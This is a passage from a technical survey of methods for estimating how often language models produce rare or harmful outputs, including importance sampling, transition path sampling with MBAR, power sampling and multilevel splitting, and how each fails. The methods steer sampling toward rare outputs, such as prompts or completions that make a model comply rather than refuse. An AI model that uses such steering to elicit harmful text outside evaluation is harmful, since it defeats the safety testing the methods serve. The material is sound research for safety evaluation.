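| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD in all three models. ITGIS was better in the smallest model and MHIS in the largest, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, as Wu and Hilton suggest. An estimate that is 3.8 times too low, or 11 times too high, has a loss of 1.48, so even the lowest average loss reflects large errors. Results also varied widely between distributions. In the four-layer model, the loss of MHIS ranged from 0.55 on the "A for American" prompts to 2.30 on capitalized words from Python code, where the best constant estimate had a loss of 2.49.

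### Why an unbiased estimator returns zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the calibration because it uses the probabilities an evaluator is trying to estimate. The calibration also turns every estimate of zero into the constant b, which makes a failed search look like a small but reasonable probability. They re-evaluated the methods on the same benchmark without relying on calibration, and both importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

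In theory, importance sampling is unbiased, but that only guarantees that its estimates are correct on average over many runs. If the event has probability Q under the proposal, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − Q)^n, as Beh, Flayac and colleagues point out in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026). Suppose a token has a true probability of 10^−9 and the tilt raises this to 10^−6. With 65,536 draws, about 94% of runs return zero, and nearly all the others have a single hit. If every successful prompt has a weight of 0.001, a single hit gives an estimate of about 1.5 × 10^−8, which is 15 times too high. The expected value of the estimate is exactly 10^−9, but no individual run comes close to it.

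Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that reliably estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly exp(L) draws, where L is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the distribution of successful prompts. In the example, exp(L) is 1/Q, or a million, about 15 times the budget. They also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the weighted draws, which is zero in a run without hits.

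The calculation assumes independent draws, but the steps of an MHIS walk are correlated. All 32 walks also start from ordinary prompts and may not reach one that produces the chosen token in 3,072 steps. The tilt rewards prompts that raise the chosen token's score even if another token scores higher, so a walk can reach high-scoring prompts without ever producing the chosen token. MHIS is also biased, because a finite walk only approximates q and the ratio that replaces the unknown Z adds further bias. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that importance sampling is unbiased for unnormalized quantities, but for the normalized distribution it proves only convergence as the number of draws grows.

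An estimate of zero can still give an upper bound, but only under stronger assumptions. If the draws from q are independent, the 3/n rule bounds the event's probability under q. Multiplying that bound by the largest weight a successful prompt could have gives a bound under p. In the three-kind example, that weight is 2.09/10,000, so 1,000 draws without a hit would give a bound of about 6 × 10^−7. For a real model, the evaluator would need to know the largest possible weight and how many independent draws the walks were equivalent to.

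The problem may get worse with larger models. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a low-compute, gradient-based test that screens out poor proposals before the model evaluates them. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model from 2019, both versions gave estimates that were far from the known answers and tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that the walks rarely reached the event and that the effective sample sizes were tiny. They also mention a multiple-try variant but report no results for it.

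### Scoring an estimate of zero

To compare methods without calibration, Parulekar and Liu needed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Their shifted-power loss is

P^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − P) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from P to E.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every probability between the true value and the estimate, and counts probabilities near zero more heavily. The three settings have separate roles:

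- **α** sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. The loss treats them about equally at 1.5 and penalizes underestimates more at higher values. With α = 2 and γ = 0, it is the Itakura-Saito loss with ε added to both P and E.
- **ε** is a tiny number that keeps the loss finite at zero.
- **γ** gives rarer events extra weight. At γ = 1, the same relative error counts ten times as much for an event that is ten times rarer.

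The table shows the losses for a token with a true probability of 10^−5, using γ = 0 and the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu chose.

| Estimate | Itakura-Saito | Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | Shifted-power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 59 | 992 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 59 | 5.9 |
| Zero | infinite | about 3,400 | about 30 million |

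For a token with a true probability of 10^−9, an estimate of zero gives a loss of only about 30 at α = 1.5 and 3,000 at α = 2. A few estimates of zero for more common tokens can therefore dominate a method's average loss, which depends heavily on ε. Parulekar and Liu found that the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε increased.

The new scores reversed the earlier ranking. At α = 1.5, QLD's average losses were 67, 54 and 47 in the one-, two- and four-layer models, compared with 456, 453 and 380 for MHIS and 225, 443 and 707 for ITGIS. QLD beat both importance samplers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Some of the improvement comes from Parulekar and Liu's fix to the public QLD code, where a tolerance check had rejected valid points during the search for the direction.

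QLD is also inaccurate. It tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. This matters little when α is 2, and an overestimate is usually the less dangerous error in a safety test, but it can still lead auditors to investigate failures that hardly ever happen. Parulekar and Liu also introduce a splitting method that works on activations.

The calibrated loss measures how informative the estimates are to someone who already knows the answers for similar tokens, and MHIS did well by that standard. The uncalibrated loss scores the estimate an evaluator would get in practice. An evaluator could compromise by calibrating on tokens common enough for ordinary sampling, as Wu and Hilton did when choosing T, but the fit would then have to hold for tokens up to a million times rarer.

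The known answers are uncertain for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with a probability of 10^−9 should appear only about 4.3 times in 2^32 prompts, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. At 10^−7, the error is about 5%. Choosing tokens by their measured probability adds a bias, because a token had to appear at least five times to be included. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10^−10 would appear that often about 7% of the time, and its measured probability would then be at least twice the true value. At the bottom of the range, some estimates that look too low may therefore be less wrong than they seem, although this noise is far too small to explain the zeros.

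The methods' running times also differ greatly, even with equal numbers of model calls. For the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu report a median time per token of 132 seconds for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD, which can use the same recorded activations for every token.

### The distance to harmful text

A sampler that did well on this benchmark still could not be applied directly to harmful text. The benchmark's event is a single token, so the sampler can use the model's score for that token, and the gradient of that score, to search for prompts that produce it. Harmful answers can be worded in many ways, so no single token's score measures how close a prompt is to producing one. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out.

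Deterministic decoding also makes the task easier, because one model call is enough to tell whether a prompt succeeds. At an ordinary temperature, each prompt has its own harm rate, and estimating it takes many answers.

The walk also needs p(x), both to choose replacement tokens and to decide whether to accept them. Wu and Hilton know the formula for p(x) because they wrote the input distributions themselves, with independent tokens. Nobody has such a formula for the prompts that users send. For those, Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate language model as the input distribution, since its token probabilities multiply to give p(x). Changing an early token would then change the probabilities of all the later ones, so each step would have to recompute them.

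An event can be defined for longer outputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of buggy code, defined as code for which GPT-4 answers "YES" when asked whether it contains bugs. Brute force is then no longer a practical way to get the known answers. With 200-token outputs, 2^32 prompts would require about 860 billion generated tokens and 4.3 billion judge verdicts for a single model and input distribution.

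## Rewriting a story from a random point

A sampler for harmful answers must score the whole text rather than a single token. Dorman and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, ran a random walk over completions from TinyStories-8M, and used reading difficulty as a proxy for harm. The model was trained on simple children's stories, so text that only an adult could follow counts as a failure. It is also small enough that they could draw about 4.2 million ordinary completions for comparison.

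Every completion is 100 tokens long and continues the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc", at temperature 1. The score is the automated readability index (ARI), which estimates the reading age a text requires:

ARI = 4.71 × (characters / words) + 0.5 × (words / sentences) − 21.43.

An ARI of 1 corresponds to a child of five or six and an ARI of 14 to a university student. Dorman and colleagues computed the ARI over the prompt and completion together and capped it at 15. In a second set of runs, they used the log-probability of the completion as the score.

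### One step of the walk

The sampler is a form of Metropolis-Hastings called transition path sampling, which physicists and chemists use to study rare trajectories of physical systems. In the version for text, each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the completion.
2. Keep the text before that point and have the model write the rest again.
3. Compute the score of the new text.
4. Accept the new text with probability min(1, exp(−λ × (new score − old score))). Otherwise keep the old text and count it again.

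The number λ is the bias. A negative λ favours high scores, a positive one favours low scores, and at zero the chain accepts every rewrite. The target is an exponentially tilted version of the model's distribution,

p_λ(x) = p(x) × exp(−λ × S(x)) / Z(λ),

where p(x) is the model's probability for completion x, S(x) is its score and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Wu and Hilton tilted their distribution of prompts in the same way.

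The acceptance rule contains no model probabilities because they cancel. Call the kept text a, the old ending b and the new ending b′, with scores S and S′ for the two complete texts. The model's probability is p(a) × p(b|a) for the old text and p(a) × p(b′|a) for the new one. The proposal suggests b′ with probability p(b′|a), and a step in the other direction would suggest b with probability p(b|a). The Metropolis-Hastings ratio is then

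[p(a) × p(b′|a) × exp(−λS′) × p(b|a)] / [p(a) × p(b|a) × exp(−λS) × p(b′|a)] = exp(−λ × (S′ − S)).

The model's probabilities affect the sampling only because the model proposes more probable endings more often, so the evaluator doesn't need access to its weights or token probabilities. The interface must let the model continue a partly written answer, and the evaluator must use the decoding setting for which they want to know the rate of harmful outputs.

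The chance of picking a particular cut point also cancels here, because all completions have the same length. If lengths vary, the ratio needs an extra factor of the old length divided by the new length. Replacing a 400-token answer with a 100-token one would multiply the ratio by 4.

In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues worked through a step by hand. The current text is "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", which has 30 letters in seven words and one sentence, so its ARI is 4.71 × 30/7 + 0.5 × 7 − 21.43 = 2.26. The proposal changes the last word to "cloudy", which lowers the ARI to 0.91. With λ = −0.1, the acceptance probability is exp(0.1 × (0.91 − 2.26)) = exp(−0.135), or 0.87. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.94, which is above 0.87, so the chain keeps "dazzling". At λ = −1, the acceptance probability would be only 0.26.

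### Raising the bias in stages

A stronger bias makes rare scores more common. If ordinary completions had normally distributed scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, tilting would shift the mean by −4λ and leave the standard deviation unchanged.

| Bias λ | Mean score | Share of texts scoring above 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| −0.5 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| −1 | 6 | 1 in 740 |
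| −1.5 | 8 | 1 in 44 |
| −2 | 10 | 1 in 6 |

The real scores were far from normally distributed, but the same principle applies. A chain that started from an ordinary completion at the strongest bias might take a very long time to reach texts typical of that bias. Dorman and colleagues therefore increased the bias gradually, which is called annealing. The final text at one bias becomes the starting text at the next. Neighbouring biases have similar target distributions, so each stage starts close to texts typical of its bias.

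They used ten bias values in each direction, to reach both very simple and very complicated text. Each chain took 40,000 steps at each value, and the total of 400,000 samples per bias implies ten chains per direction. The 20 bias values together gave 8 million completions per score. Each step rewrites about 50 tokens on average, so the walks generated about 400 million tokens, close to the 420 million in the 4.2 million direct completions of 100 tokens each.

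Annealing has two drawbacks. The stages have to run one after another, and samples at different biases are correlated because they come from the same chain.

### From biased samples to one distribution

Before combining the samples, Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each run as burn-in. They then computed R-hat for the scores at each bias and dropped the whole set of samples from any bias where it was 1.1 or more. In an example from their talk, the values are 1.001, 1.005, 1.009 and 1.14, so the filter removes the last set. Their formula leaves out the square root, so their 1.1 corresponds to about 1.05 on the scale used earlier, still well above the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. About 7 million of the 8 million completions remained. Burn-in accounts for 0.8 million of the roughly 1 million lost, so the filter can have removed only a few of the 20 sets.

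The remaining samples come from many different distributions. To combine them into an estimate for the original model, Dorman and colleagues used the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), a method from computational chemistry. It treats all the samples as draws from one large mixture and gives each text the importance weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ_j [a_j × exp(−λ_j × S(x)) / Z(λ_j)],

where a_j is the share of the pooled samples drawn at bias λ_j. The estimated probability of an event is the sum of the weights of the texts in which it occurs, divided by the total number of texts. The constants Z(λ_j) are unknown, but each one must equal the average of w(x) × exp(−λ_j × S(x)) over the pool. MBAR solves these equations together. One simple way is to start with guesses, compute the weights, update the constants, and repeat until they stop changing.

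In a small example, texts can score only 0, 1 or 2. An evaluator takes 1,000 direct draws and 1,000 from a distribution in which each extra point makes a text 100 times more likely.

| Score | Model probability | Expected direct draws | Expected tilted draws | MBAR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 990 | 332 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 9.9 | 332 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 336 | 0.0006 |

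The direct draws alone would probably contain no text that scores 2. In the tilted draws, scores of 1 and 2 are about equally common, and dividing by the factor of 100 makes a score of 2 a hundredth as probable as a score of 1. MBAR gives the same answer, because 336 × 0.0006 / 2,000 is about 0.0001.

This works only because both sets of draws include texts with scores of 0 and 1. If the tilted draws all scored 2, they would share no scores with the direct draws, and the relative size of the two groups would be unknown. Dorman and colleagues checked for overlap by estimating how likely a text from one bias would be to appear at another. They found enough overlap between neighbouring biases, following a guideline that values as low as 0.03 are sufficient. Like R-hat, this check can't reveal texts that every chain missed. They also added 200,000 direct completions to the pool to link it to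 the untilted model.

### What the biased chains found

Direct sampling left many bins empty in the tails of the histogram. For ARI, it produced no values outside the range of the training stories, while the combined estimate extended well beyond it. In their talk, Dorman and colleagues reported probabilities as low as 10^−14 from about a million samples, which they called a 10^8-fold improvement. That factor compares 10^−14 with 10^−6, the probability of an event that would appear about once in a million direct draws, and doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimates.

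A repeat of the comparison on four other prompts used half as many steps per bias. The biased chains reached further than direct sampling in every tail except one. A different series of biases might have fixed that one, but an evaluator with thousands of prompts could not tune the series by hand for each.

The completions with the most extreme ARI scores were largely repetitive nonsense rather than sophisticated prose. One features a friend named "Trurururu" and then repeats "ru" dozens of times. A very long nonsense word raises the number of characters per word, and so the ARI. The model also gave many of these texts a high probability, because a repetition is likely to continue once it has started. This is useful to know about the model, and Dorman and colleagues suggest counting repeated tokens as a low-compute filter for such output. But the probability in the tail is then largely the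 probability of repetitive nonsense, which most people would not call text that is too difficult for children.

### Chains that stop moving

Strongly biased chains often got stuck in this repetitive text. With λ = −1, a chain at a text with the maximum score of 15 accepts a rewrite that scores 2 with probability exp(−13), or about 1 in 440,000. A chain that got only such proposals would probably stay there for all of its 40,000 steps. Capping the score at 15 helped, because without the cap a single very long word could make escape far less likely.

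The start of the text is hardest to change. In a 100-token completion, only about 4% of cuts come early enough to rewrite the fifth token. Those cuts also discard nearly everything that gave the text its high score, so the chain will probably reject the result. In the example, 40,000 steps include about 1,600 such proposals. If each scored around 2, fewer than one chain in 250 would accept any of them.

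The first token never changes, because the earliest cut comes just after it. This probably mattered little here, since a prompt that stops in the middle of "rhinoceros" almost determines the next token, but it could ruin the estimate in a safety test. Suppose one answer in 10,000 starts with "Sure", all the others start with "Sorry", and only answers starting with "Sure" are ever harmful. Ten chains would almost certainly all start with "Sorry", and none could then reach a harmful answer, however long it ran. The second condition of the ergodic theorem fails, although allowing a cut before the first token would restore it.

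Slow movement in the rest of the text is harder to fix. One option that Dorman and colleagues propose but did not test is parallel tempering, in which chains with different biases run side by side and sometimes swap texts. A swap between chains i and j has acceptance probability

min(1, exp((λ_i − λ_j) × (S_i − S_j))).

If a chain at λ = −1 is stuck on a text scoring 15 and its neighbour at λ = −0.9 has a text scoring 13, the probability of accepting a swap between them is exp(−0.2), or 82%. Repeated swaps can move the stuck text step by step to weaker biases, where the chains can rewrite it more easily.

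They also suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, so that a step could change the opening and keep the rest. A smaller model or a modified prompt could also produce the rewrites. The model's probabilities would then no longer cancel, so the evaluator would need access to them.

### Confidence intervals without a known answer

Dorman and colleagues computed the 96% confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole chains. For each of 100 resamples, they repeated the burn-in, the R-hat filter and MBAR, then dropped the most extreme estimates at each end. Resampling whole chains keeps each chain's steps and biases together, so the intervals account for autocorrelation and for the correlation that annealing creates between biases.

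Resampling can't add texts that no chain produced. Suppose each of ten chains has a 10% chance of reaching some important kind of text. In about 35% of experiments, no chain reaches it, so every bootstrap histogram omits it and the interval doesn't account for it. If exactly one chain reaches it, about 35% of the bootstrap histograms omit that chain, so the interval is much wider than when no chain reaches it, even though the sample is better.

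Dorman and colleagues also compared the full estimates with those from only the first half of the steps at each bias. The estimates for most bins changed little, but in some tail bins the change was nearly as large as the final estimate. They conclude that the tail estimates may still change substantially but are probably of the right order of magnitude.

That conclusion is too generous if the estimates were rising. If the change was 90% of the final value, the estimate from the first half was only a tenth of the final one, and if the change was 99%, it was only a hundredth. An estimate that has just grown tenfold may well grow tenfold again. Falling estimates would be less worrying, because a change as large as the final value would mean only that they had halved.

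The changes were also comparable to the half-widths of the confidence intervals, or slightly smaller. Some of this is noise, since doubling the run would typically move the estimate by about one standard error, or half the half-width of a 96% interval, even if the two halves were independent and unbiased. The larger changes suggest bias as well. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, doubling the run should change the estimate, on average, by as much as the bias that remains. An interval whose centre is off by its own half-width contains the true value only about half the time, whatever its nominal confidence level. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend longer chains over more chains.

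The comparison with direct sampling also depends on the estimates it is meant to support. For a bin with no direct hits, the 96% Wilson interval from 4.2 million draws runs from zero to about one in a million. Expressing its width as a relative error requires dividing by the bin's true probability, which is unknown. Dorman and colleagues used two values in its place, one of which was the MBAR estimate itself. Dividing by 10^−14 gives direct sampling a relative error of about 50 million, which is correct only if the bin's true probability is 10^−14.

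Direct sampling provides independent evidence only down to probabilities of about one in a million, where 4.2 million draws give about four hits. For rarer events, the intervals show how well chains of this length agree with one another, but not how far their estimates are from the true probability. Seeing an event of probability 10^−14 even once by direct sampling would take about 10^16 tokens, roughly ten times the monthly total for Google's Gemini models that Dorman and colleagues cite.

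Some checks would take less compute. One is to draw as many completions as Wu and Hilton drew prompts for each input distribution, which would take about 430 billion tokens from a very small model. This would test the estimates down to about 10^−9, and no judge is needed to compute the ARI. Another check is to run the annealing in reverse, starting from extreme texts at the strongest bias and reducing the bias to zero. If the two directions gave different histograms, the chains would be too short.

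### Why a harm label can't guide the walk

A safety evaluator might try using the judge's verdict as the score, with 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The tilted distribution would look ideal. If the harm rate is one in a million, a bias of λ = −13.8 makes each harmful text a million times more likely relative to the harmless ones, so harmful texts make up half of the tilted distribution.

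The bias does not help the chain find its first harmful text. When the current text is harmless, every harmless rewrite also scores 0, so the chain accepts it, as it would with no bias. Until the first harmful text appears, the chain is an inefficient way of sampling from the model. If it starts from an ordinary completion, it has at most a 4% chance of producing a harmful text in 40,000 steps, and neither a stronger bias nor annealing raises this chance. The bias matters only after the chain reaches a harmful text. The chain then accepts a harmless rewrite about once in a million proposals, so it rarely returns to harmless text.

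With ten such chains, the most likely result is that none reaches a harmful output and the estimate is zero. If one chain reaches harmful outputs halfway through its run and stays there, R-hat as Dorman and colleagues compute it is about 2, so the filter would discard the only harmful samples.

Dorman and colleagues recommend guiding the walk with a different score that has many possible values and correlates with harm, such as a count of words that often occur in unsafe text. The evaluator then uses the judge's verdicts only at the end, when adding up the MBAR weights of the harmful texts. With enough samples, an imperfect proxy therefore does not make the estimate wrong, but collecting enough can take impractically long.

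The proxy is useful only if it rises before the text becomes harmful. An answer that begins to comply, or gives one of five dangerous steps, should score higher than a refusal, so that the chain can keep partial progress and build on it. A count of dangerous words may not score these answers higher, because a refusal that includes an explanation of the dangers of explosives contains some of the same words as instructions for making them.

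Every common kind of harmful text also needs a high proxy score. Suppose the harm rate is one in a million, but only a tenth of the harmful texts have high scores. The chains will reach that tenth but probably miss the rest, so the estimate will be ten times too low.

The opposite problem is harmless text with a high score. A strong bias can produce text like the "rururu" stories, and if the score is a word count, the chains could end up repeating one flagged word for 100 tokens. A cap on the score or a penalty for repetition limits this, but each covers only a loophole that someone has already noticed. The proxy must also take little compute, since the sampler computes it at every step. The judge's compute matters less, because it can score a random subset of the texts afterwards.

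Nobody has yet shown that such a proxy works for harm with this sampler. Dorman and colleagues list a safety metric on a larger model as future work.

### The same move in power sampling

A better-known use of the same move is to find correct answers rather than rare ones. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used it to draw answers from a language model's power distribution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to p(x)^α, with α above 1. This is exponential tilting with the log-probability as the score and λ = 1 − α, so their usual choice of α = 4 corresponds to λ = −3.

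Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose 40% of answers begin with A and all continue the same way, while 60% begin with B and split equally between three continuations. With α = 2, power sampling gives answers beginning with A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and those beginning with B a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so 57% of answers begin with A. At the equivalent temperature, the first-token weights are 0.4² for A and 0.6² for B, so only 31% of answers begin with A.

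Karan and Du cut the text at a random point, regenerate the rest and apply the Metropolis-Hastings rule. They warn that the number of steps needed to reach the target can grow exponentially, especially for long texts, and *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) repeats the warning. To reduce the problem, Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. At each stage, they start from the previous stage's result, add a block and take about ten steps. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% it reached after reinforcement learning. Accuracy stopped improving after about ten steps per block, but this doesn't show that the chain had reached its target.

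In a later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) explain why ten steps may be too few. An answer often depends on a few early decisions, such as which proof method to use, and a random cut rarely comes early enough to change them. In a simplified model of reasoning as a branching tree, they prove that the number of steps needed grows at least in proportion to T/b, where T is the answer's length and b is the position of the first decision. For a 3,000-token answer with a decision at token 10, that is on the order of 300 steps. The decision to refuse or comply also tends to come early, so a sampler for harmful answers would have the same problem.

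Their remedy is to cut more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. In the tree model, the number of steps then grows with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens. When they regenerated answers from such points, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from points where uncertainty hardly rose. The acceptance rule has to correct for the uneven choice of cuts, and this correction requires the model's token probabilities.

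Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, find that the original sampler does not reach its target in realistic running times. Over 400 steps, their chains moved less and less as α increased and behaved almost like a search that accepts only more probable text, because the log-probabilities of two long passages can differ by tens of units. If the model itself proposed the rewrites, the chance of accepting one with a log-probability 10 lower than the current text's would be about 1 in 22,000 at α = 2 and 1 in 10 trillion at α = 4, so a run of ten steps would almost never accept one.

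Talwar and colleagues argue that the gains in accuracy come from selecting probable answers, and that generating several answers and keeping the most probable one works about as well. Zhou and colleagues report that their improved sampler beat this simple method in most comparisons at a similar token budget, so the dispute is not settled.

A sampler can also give better answers because it has not converged. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution more closely, one model collapsed into very short answers, since shorter texts tend to have higher total probability. The usual samplers avoided this only because they never got close enough to the target. When estimating a harm rate, failing to converge would make the estimate wrong, because the weights are correct only if the samples come from the stated distribution. A chain that reaches a harmful answer and stays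 there shows that the model can produce it, but the time it spends there can't be converted into a probability.

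## Copying promising samples and discarding the rest

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by following a population of samples rather than a single chain. In each round, it copies the samples that come closest to the event, discards the others, and records the share that survives.

Suppose the harm rate is one in a million and a score rises as a text gets closer to being harmful. An evaluator picks six thresholds so that a tenth of all texts pass the first, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on. The sixth threshold is the harmful event itself, so the harm rate is 0.1^6. The evaluator then estimates the six fractions one at a time:

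1. Draw 1,000 texts from the model and count how many pass the first threshold. About 100 will.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 texts again.
3. Change the copies at random so that they differ from one another, without letting any fall back below the threshold.
4. Count how many pass the next threshold, and repeat.
5. After the sixth count, multiply the six fractions.

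In the ideal case, the 1,000 texts at each step are independent draws from the texts above the current threshold. The number that pass then has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 9.5, or a relative error of 9.5%. Over six steps, the relative error grows to √6 × 9.5%, or about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million texts to match that, while splitting used 6,000, plus the work of changing the copies. For an event ten times rarer, splitting would need one more step of 1,000 texts, while direct sampling would need ten times as many texts in total.

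In practice nobody knows where to put the thresholds, so adaptive multilevel splitting sets each one during the run, at the score that a fixed share of the current samples exceed. The thresholds are then random instead of the fractions of samples that pass them, but in the ideal case the error is about the same as with fixed thresholds.

Splitting needs a score with intermediate values to identify promising samples. A judge's yes-or-no verdict has none, which was also a problem for the random walk over completions. Even a graded score doesn't help if nothing earlier in the text makes harm more likely. For example, if a single token with a probability of one in a million decides whether an answer is harmful, no partial answer before it is more promising than any other, so splitting has no basis for choosing which samples to copy.

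### Copies with a shared ancestor

The ideal case assumes that step 3 makes the copies independent. If step 3 left them unchanged, the 1,000 texts would include only 100 distinct ones after the first threshold, ten after the second and one after the third. At the fourth threshold all 1,000 copies would pass or fail together, and the procedure would give no more information than the original 1,000 draws.

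Real samplers fall between these extremes. Suppose each survivor has ten copies, and the correlation between two copies' chances of passing the next threshold is 0.5. The design effect for repeated answers to a prompt also applies to copies of a survivor, and here it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The last five steps then contribute 5.5 times as much variance as in the ideal case, and the relative error of the final estimate rises from 23% to about 51%. Direct sampling could match that error with about 3.9 million texts, instead of the 18 million needed to match 23%. The 51% figure is still too low, because texts also share grandparents and older ancestors, which makes the errors at different steps correlated.

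An evaluator therefore can't calculate an error bar by treating the samples in the final population as independent. The simplest remedy is to run the whole procedure several times from fresh starting samples and compare the results, since separate runs share no ancestors. But repeated runs reveal only random error, and the next method shows how much error they can miss.

### Splitting on a model's activations

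Parulekar and Liu applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the rare-token benchmark, where the event is that a random prompt makes a small transformer give its highest score to one chosen token. Their sampler doesn't search over prompts. It works on the 512 numbers that the model's last layer produces, because small random changes make sense for numbers but not for words. For each token it works as follows:

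1. Record and rescale the activations on 65,536 random prompts, as for QLD, the earlier method that recombines activations.
2. Fit a probability distribution to them. The default treats the 512 rescaled numbers as independent, each following a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution.
3. Score an activation by the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score of any other token. The event occurs when the gap reaches zero.
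4. Start with 2,000 recorded activations. Set the threshold at the 60th percentile of their scores, so that about 40% survive, and copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
5. Refresh each copy with 900 steps of MCMC, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches zero, and multiply the surviving fractions.

If each level keeps 40% of the samples, estimating a token probability of 10^−9 takes about 23 levels and about 41 million proposed moves. Each move needs only the last stage of the model's computation.

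The refreshing step uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a version of Metropolis-Hastings that uses a gradient. From the current point u, it proposes

u + h × (gradient of log π at u) + √(2h) × (random normal noise),

where π is the fitted distribution and h the step size. The gradient points towards more typical activations, not towards the chosen token. Only the rising thresholds push the population towards the event, while the gradient keeps the copies plausible. In tuning, a plain random walk did worse than MALA even with twice as many steps.

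| Average loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in both directions count equally (α = 1.5): splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Same loss: QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Underestimates count more (α = 2): splitting | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| Same loss: QLD | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |

QLD was the strongest competitor, but with the symmetric loss, splitting beat it in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt distribution. The near tie in the two-layer model came mostly from one distribution, strings of hexadecimal characters. Over the other seven, splitting had an average loss of 19 and QLD 52. When the loss penalized underestimates more, QLD did better in all three models, because it tended to overestimate while splitting sometimes underestimated by a lot.

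Neither method is accurate. An estimate that is off by a factor of about 110 has a symmetric loss of 17, although a few tokens with very bad estimates may account for much of the average loss. Splitting's advantage is mainly on the rarest tokens. For tokens with a probability above about 5 × 10^−7, QLD did better in the two larger models. Splitting is also slow, taking a median of 408 seconds per token in the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD.

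### Good mixing towards the wrong target

When splitting badly underestimates a probability, the most obvious possible cause is that the MCMC hardly moves the copies. They then stay close to their ancestors, and the later levels depend on a few lucky samples. Parulekar and Liu checked for this in three ways.

They first repeated the estimation five times for each of 264 tokens, including 24 chosen because the first run had badly underestimated them. The runs for each token agreed closely, with a typical spread of at most a factor of about 1.3, while the errors varied between tokens by factors of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the setting. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error on a logarithmic scale. Shared ancestors would have made the runs disagree, so they can't be the main cause of the errors.

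The second check was MALA's acceptance rate. The sampler tunes its step size to accept about 57% of proposals, the best rate in theory for high-dimensional problems. The actual rates were close to 57%, even in runs whose final estimates were far too low.

The third was the autocorrelation of the score. In the runs they examined, the autocorrelation time was about 9 to 13 steps, so the 900 steps at each level spanned about 70 to 100 autocorrelation times, which satisfies emcee's rule of 50.

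They trace the underestimates to the fitted distribution instead. The sampler estimates how often an activation drawn from π would produce the token, which equals the real probability only if π gives the right probability to the extreme activations that produce it. A small difference in the shape of the tail can change the estimate greatly. A value above 6 occurs about once in 1,100 draws from a standard Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, but about once in a billion draws from a standard normal distribution. If the token needs one activation above 6 and the real activations follow the Student-t, a sampler that uses the normal distribution will converge smoothly to about the same answer on every run, and that answer will be almost a million times too low.

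A small experiment by Parulekar and Liu supports this explanation. On the two-layer model, they took 12 tokens from each of three prompt distributions, ran the sampler with tails of different thickness, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The results for the hexadecimal prompts, the hardest case, were as follows.

| Fitted distribution | Tokens at least 1,000 times too low |
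|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees (the default) | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 11 of 12 |

The change had little effect on the other two prompt distributions. Letting all 512 numbers become extreme together, instead of independently, removed the one remaining failure at 5 degrees, but one token is weak evidence for that fix. The effect of tail thickness is much clearer.

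A chain can therefore mix well and still have the wrong target. Acceptance rates, autocorrelation and R-hat all describe how the chain moves under π, and would look just as good if π had nothing to do with the model. More MCMC steps can't correct a wrong π, although a long enough run would have corrected the chains that never found the second cloud, because their target was right.

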